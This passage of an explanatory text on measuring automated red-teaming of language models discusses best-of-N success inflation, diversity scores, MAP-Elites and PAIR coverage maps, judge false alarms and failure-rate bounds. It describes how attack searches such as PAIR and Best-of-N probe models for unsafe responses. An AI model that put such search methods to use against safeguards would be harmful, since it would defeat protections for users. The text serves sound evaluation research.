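So if the search calculates expected improvement for the same input that it tests, noise can delay the search but won't trap it in an endless loop, although the delay may last longer than a small budget allows. Rounding after the search can still cause an endless loop. In the earlier example with three tones, the standard deviation at the invalid point (1, 1, 0) never falls below 0.67, however often the search repeats the formal prompt. Random changes in the scores may lead the search to try a different prompt, but this becomes less likely as the average score stabilises.

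Many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works, which makes such repeats look productive. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

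Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best attack in an earlier study of the same requests reached 88%, though with a different judge. When one success in many tries is enough, a search that got stuck on one prompt could look almost as good as one that worked properly.

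### Scores for variety

Self-BLEU, the measure of shared wording, can reveal repeats, depending on how researchers calculate it. Suppose each of the 10 distinct failures in the earlier example appears five times among the 50, and the 10 prompts share no words. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) compares each text with all the others at once. Every prompt has an exact copy among the others, so Self-BLEU is 1, the worst possible value, as it would be for 50 copies of one prompt. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) instead describes an average over pairs of texts. Only 4 of the other 49 prompts are copies of any given one, so the average is about 0.08, which suggests great variety. If the software removes duplicates first, both versions give 0.

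Another common measure is the average distance between sentence embeddings. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that texts can be far apart by this measure without using different styles of attack or causing different kinds of harm. Prompts with almost the same wording can also get very different replies, as the two desert island questions did. If the search uses the same embeddings as the diversity score, it may miss such a failure, and the score will not show the loss.

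Different prompts can also cause nearly the same failure. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how varied the unsafe responses are.

All these scores describe only the failures that the search found. If the nearest-token step almost never picks certain words, the search will miss failures that need those words, but the failures it does find may still be very varied. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* shows how large such a gap can be. The full method found 47 failures in GPT-OSS-20B, across all six of the paper's threat categories. Without the requirement to cover every category, it still found 44 failures, but in only two categories. The diversity score fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

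### Mapping the failures

A map with fixed cells can reveal gaps that a diversity score misses. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) place each prompt on a map whose axes are how indirect its wording is and how much authority the user claims. A language model rates the prompt on both axes from 0 to 1, and a 25 × 25 grid divides the map into 625 cells. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain at least one tested prompt. The researchers define *diversity* as the number of cells whose worst prompt scores above 0.5.

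The comparison covered several searches, each with 15,000 queries. MAP-Elites keeps the worst prompt found in each cell and makes new prompts by changing the stored ones. PAIR has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt in response to the results.

| Target model | Search | Coverage | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 370 |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 61.4% | 291 |
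| GPT-OSS-20B | MAP-Elites | 36.3% | 146 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PAIR | 63.2% | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | MAP-Elites | 72.3% | 0 |
| GPT-5-Mini | PAIR | 58.6% | 0 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered far more of the map but found failures in half as many cells. Coverage therefore measures how much of the map was searched rather than how many cells had failures.

Repeating a prompt cannot raise coverage unless the language model rates it differently the second time. But the cells are only 0.04 wide, so a small change in the rating can move a prompt to a neighbouring cell. The map can also undercount failures, because two unrelated failures in the same cell count once. Its axes describe how a prompt is framed, not its topic, so a search could fill every cell while testing only a few topics.

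An empty cell may mean that the search did not reach it, or that very few prompts belong in it. Results can also vary greatly between runs. On Llama 4 Maverick, three shorter runs of MAP-Elites averaged 24.3% coverage, with a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points.

Every search on GPT-5-Mini, including random choice, reached a highest score of exactly 0.50. Munshi and colleagues interpret this as a hard limit on how badly the model behaves, but the limit may come from the scoring formula. The settings give equal weight to two judges' yes-or-no votes and to their probabilities, so a response that neither judge calls unsafe probably cannot score more than 0.5. If so, the result shows that the judges never called GPT-5-Mini's responses unsafe, which is still good evidence of safety. The researchers recommend checking the judges for bias.

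### When the judge is wrong

A search that maximises a judge's score also looks for inputs on which the judge makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected success rate for single attempts is

$$\mathrm{TPR} \times \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

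If 0.1% of responses are real failures and the judge flags 90% of them but also 1% of harmless responses, the reported failure rate is about 1.1%. This is eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the reported failures are harmless. A guided search can make this worse. If a certain kind of harmless response reliably gets a high score, the Gaussian process will predict high scores for prompts that produce it, and the search will try more of them.

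*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,642 human labels of responses to five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One attack, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a request up to 10,000 times and looks for a response that the judge flags. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks based on the judge's labels, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

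These responses were unusually hard to judge, because the researchers asked people to label only those that another automatic judge had already flagged. The judges are probably more accurate on ordinary responses, but a red-teamer who looks only at reported failures faces the same kind of selection. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Repeated tests also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, independently each time, about 14% of completely safe prompts will get at least one false alarm in 150 tests. Broadwater and Broadwater later found failures in Qwen for a similar share, 16%, of apparently safe prompts. For the other model they tested, Gemma 3n E4B, the share was only 3.8%, so the judge must have made fewer such mistakes on Gemma's responses. Some of the new failures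 in Qwen could still be false alarms.

Judge error makes it harder to compare rounding rules. A search that maximises expected improvement better may report more failures only because it finds more of the judge's mistakes. Searches that pick the nearest token may also produce strings of unrelated words, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that such strings can lead to muddled responses that judges wrongly flag. Human checks on a sample of each search's reported failures would show whether one search produces more false alarms.

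### When a search finds nothing

Suppose that 0.1% of inputs fail, and that the target model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the red-teamer tests 1,000 inputs at random, the chance of finding no failures is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

If one input in 1,000 causes a failure, 1,000 random tests have a $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$ chance of finding no failures. If 300 of the tests repeat earlier ones, only 700 count, and the chance rises to $0.999^{700} \approx 50\%$. Finding no failures in 1,000 random tests shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.30%, which is not enough to conclude that failures are rarer than one in 1,000. With 300 repeats, this bound rises to 0.43%.

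*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes another bound, borrowed from ecology. Ecologists use the share of sightings that are of species seen only once to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. A red-teamer could sort responses into kinds and do the same. If 20 kinds appeared exactly once in 1,000 random tests, the next test has about a 2% chance of producing a new kind. If no test has failed so far, a failure would be a new kind, so the chance of a failure is also at most about 2%. Repeated tests make this estimate misleading. If the red-teamer reruns the prompts that produced 12 of those 20 kinds and gets the same responses, only 8 kinds have appeared once, and the estimate falls to about 0.8% even though the reruns revealed nothing new.

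Neither calculation works for a guided search, even one without repeats, because its tests are not a random sample. If the Gaussian process wrongly predicts low scores in the region where the failures are, the search may never test that region, however large the budget.

Software testers have a similar problem with *greybox fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and uses the results to guide later ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk. Those estimates assume that the chance of finding a particular error stays the same, but it rises as the search learns. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

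A red-teamer who wants a valid bound can set aside part of the budget for random tests. If 300 of 1,000 tests are random and none of them fails, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the guided search does with the other 700. The random tests must come directly from the list of real inputs, not from rounded relaxed points.
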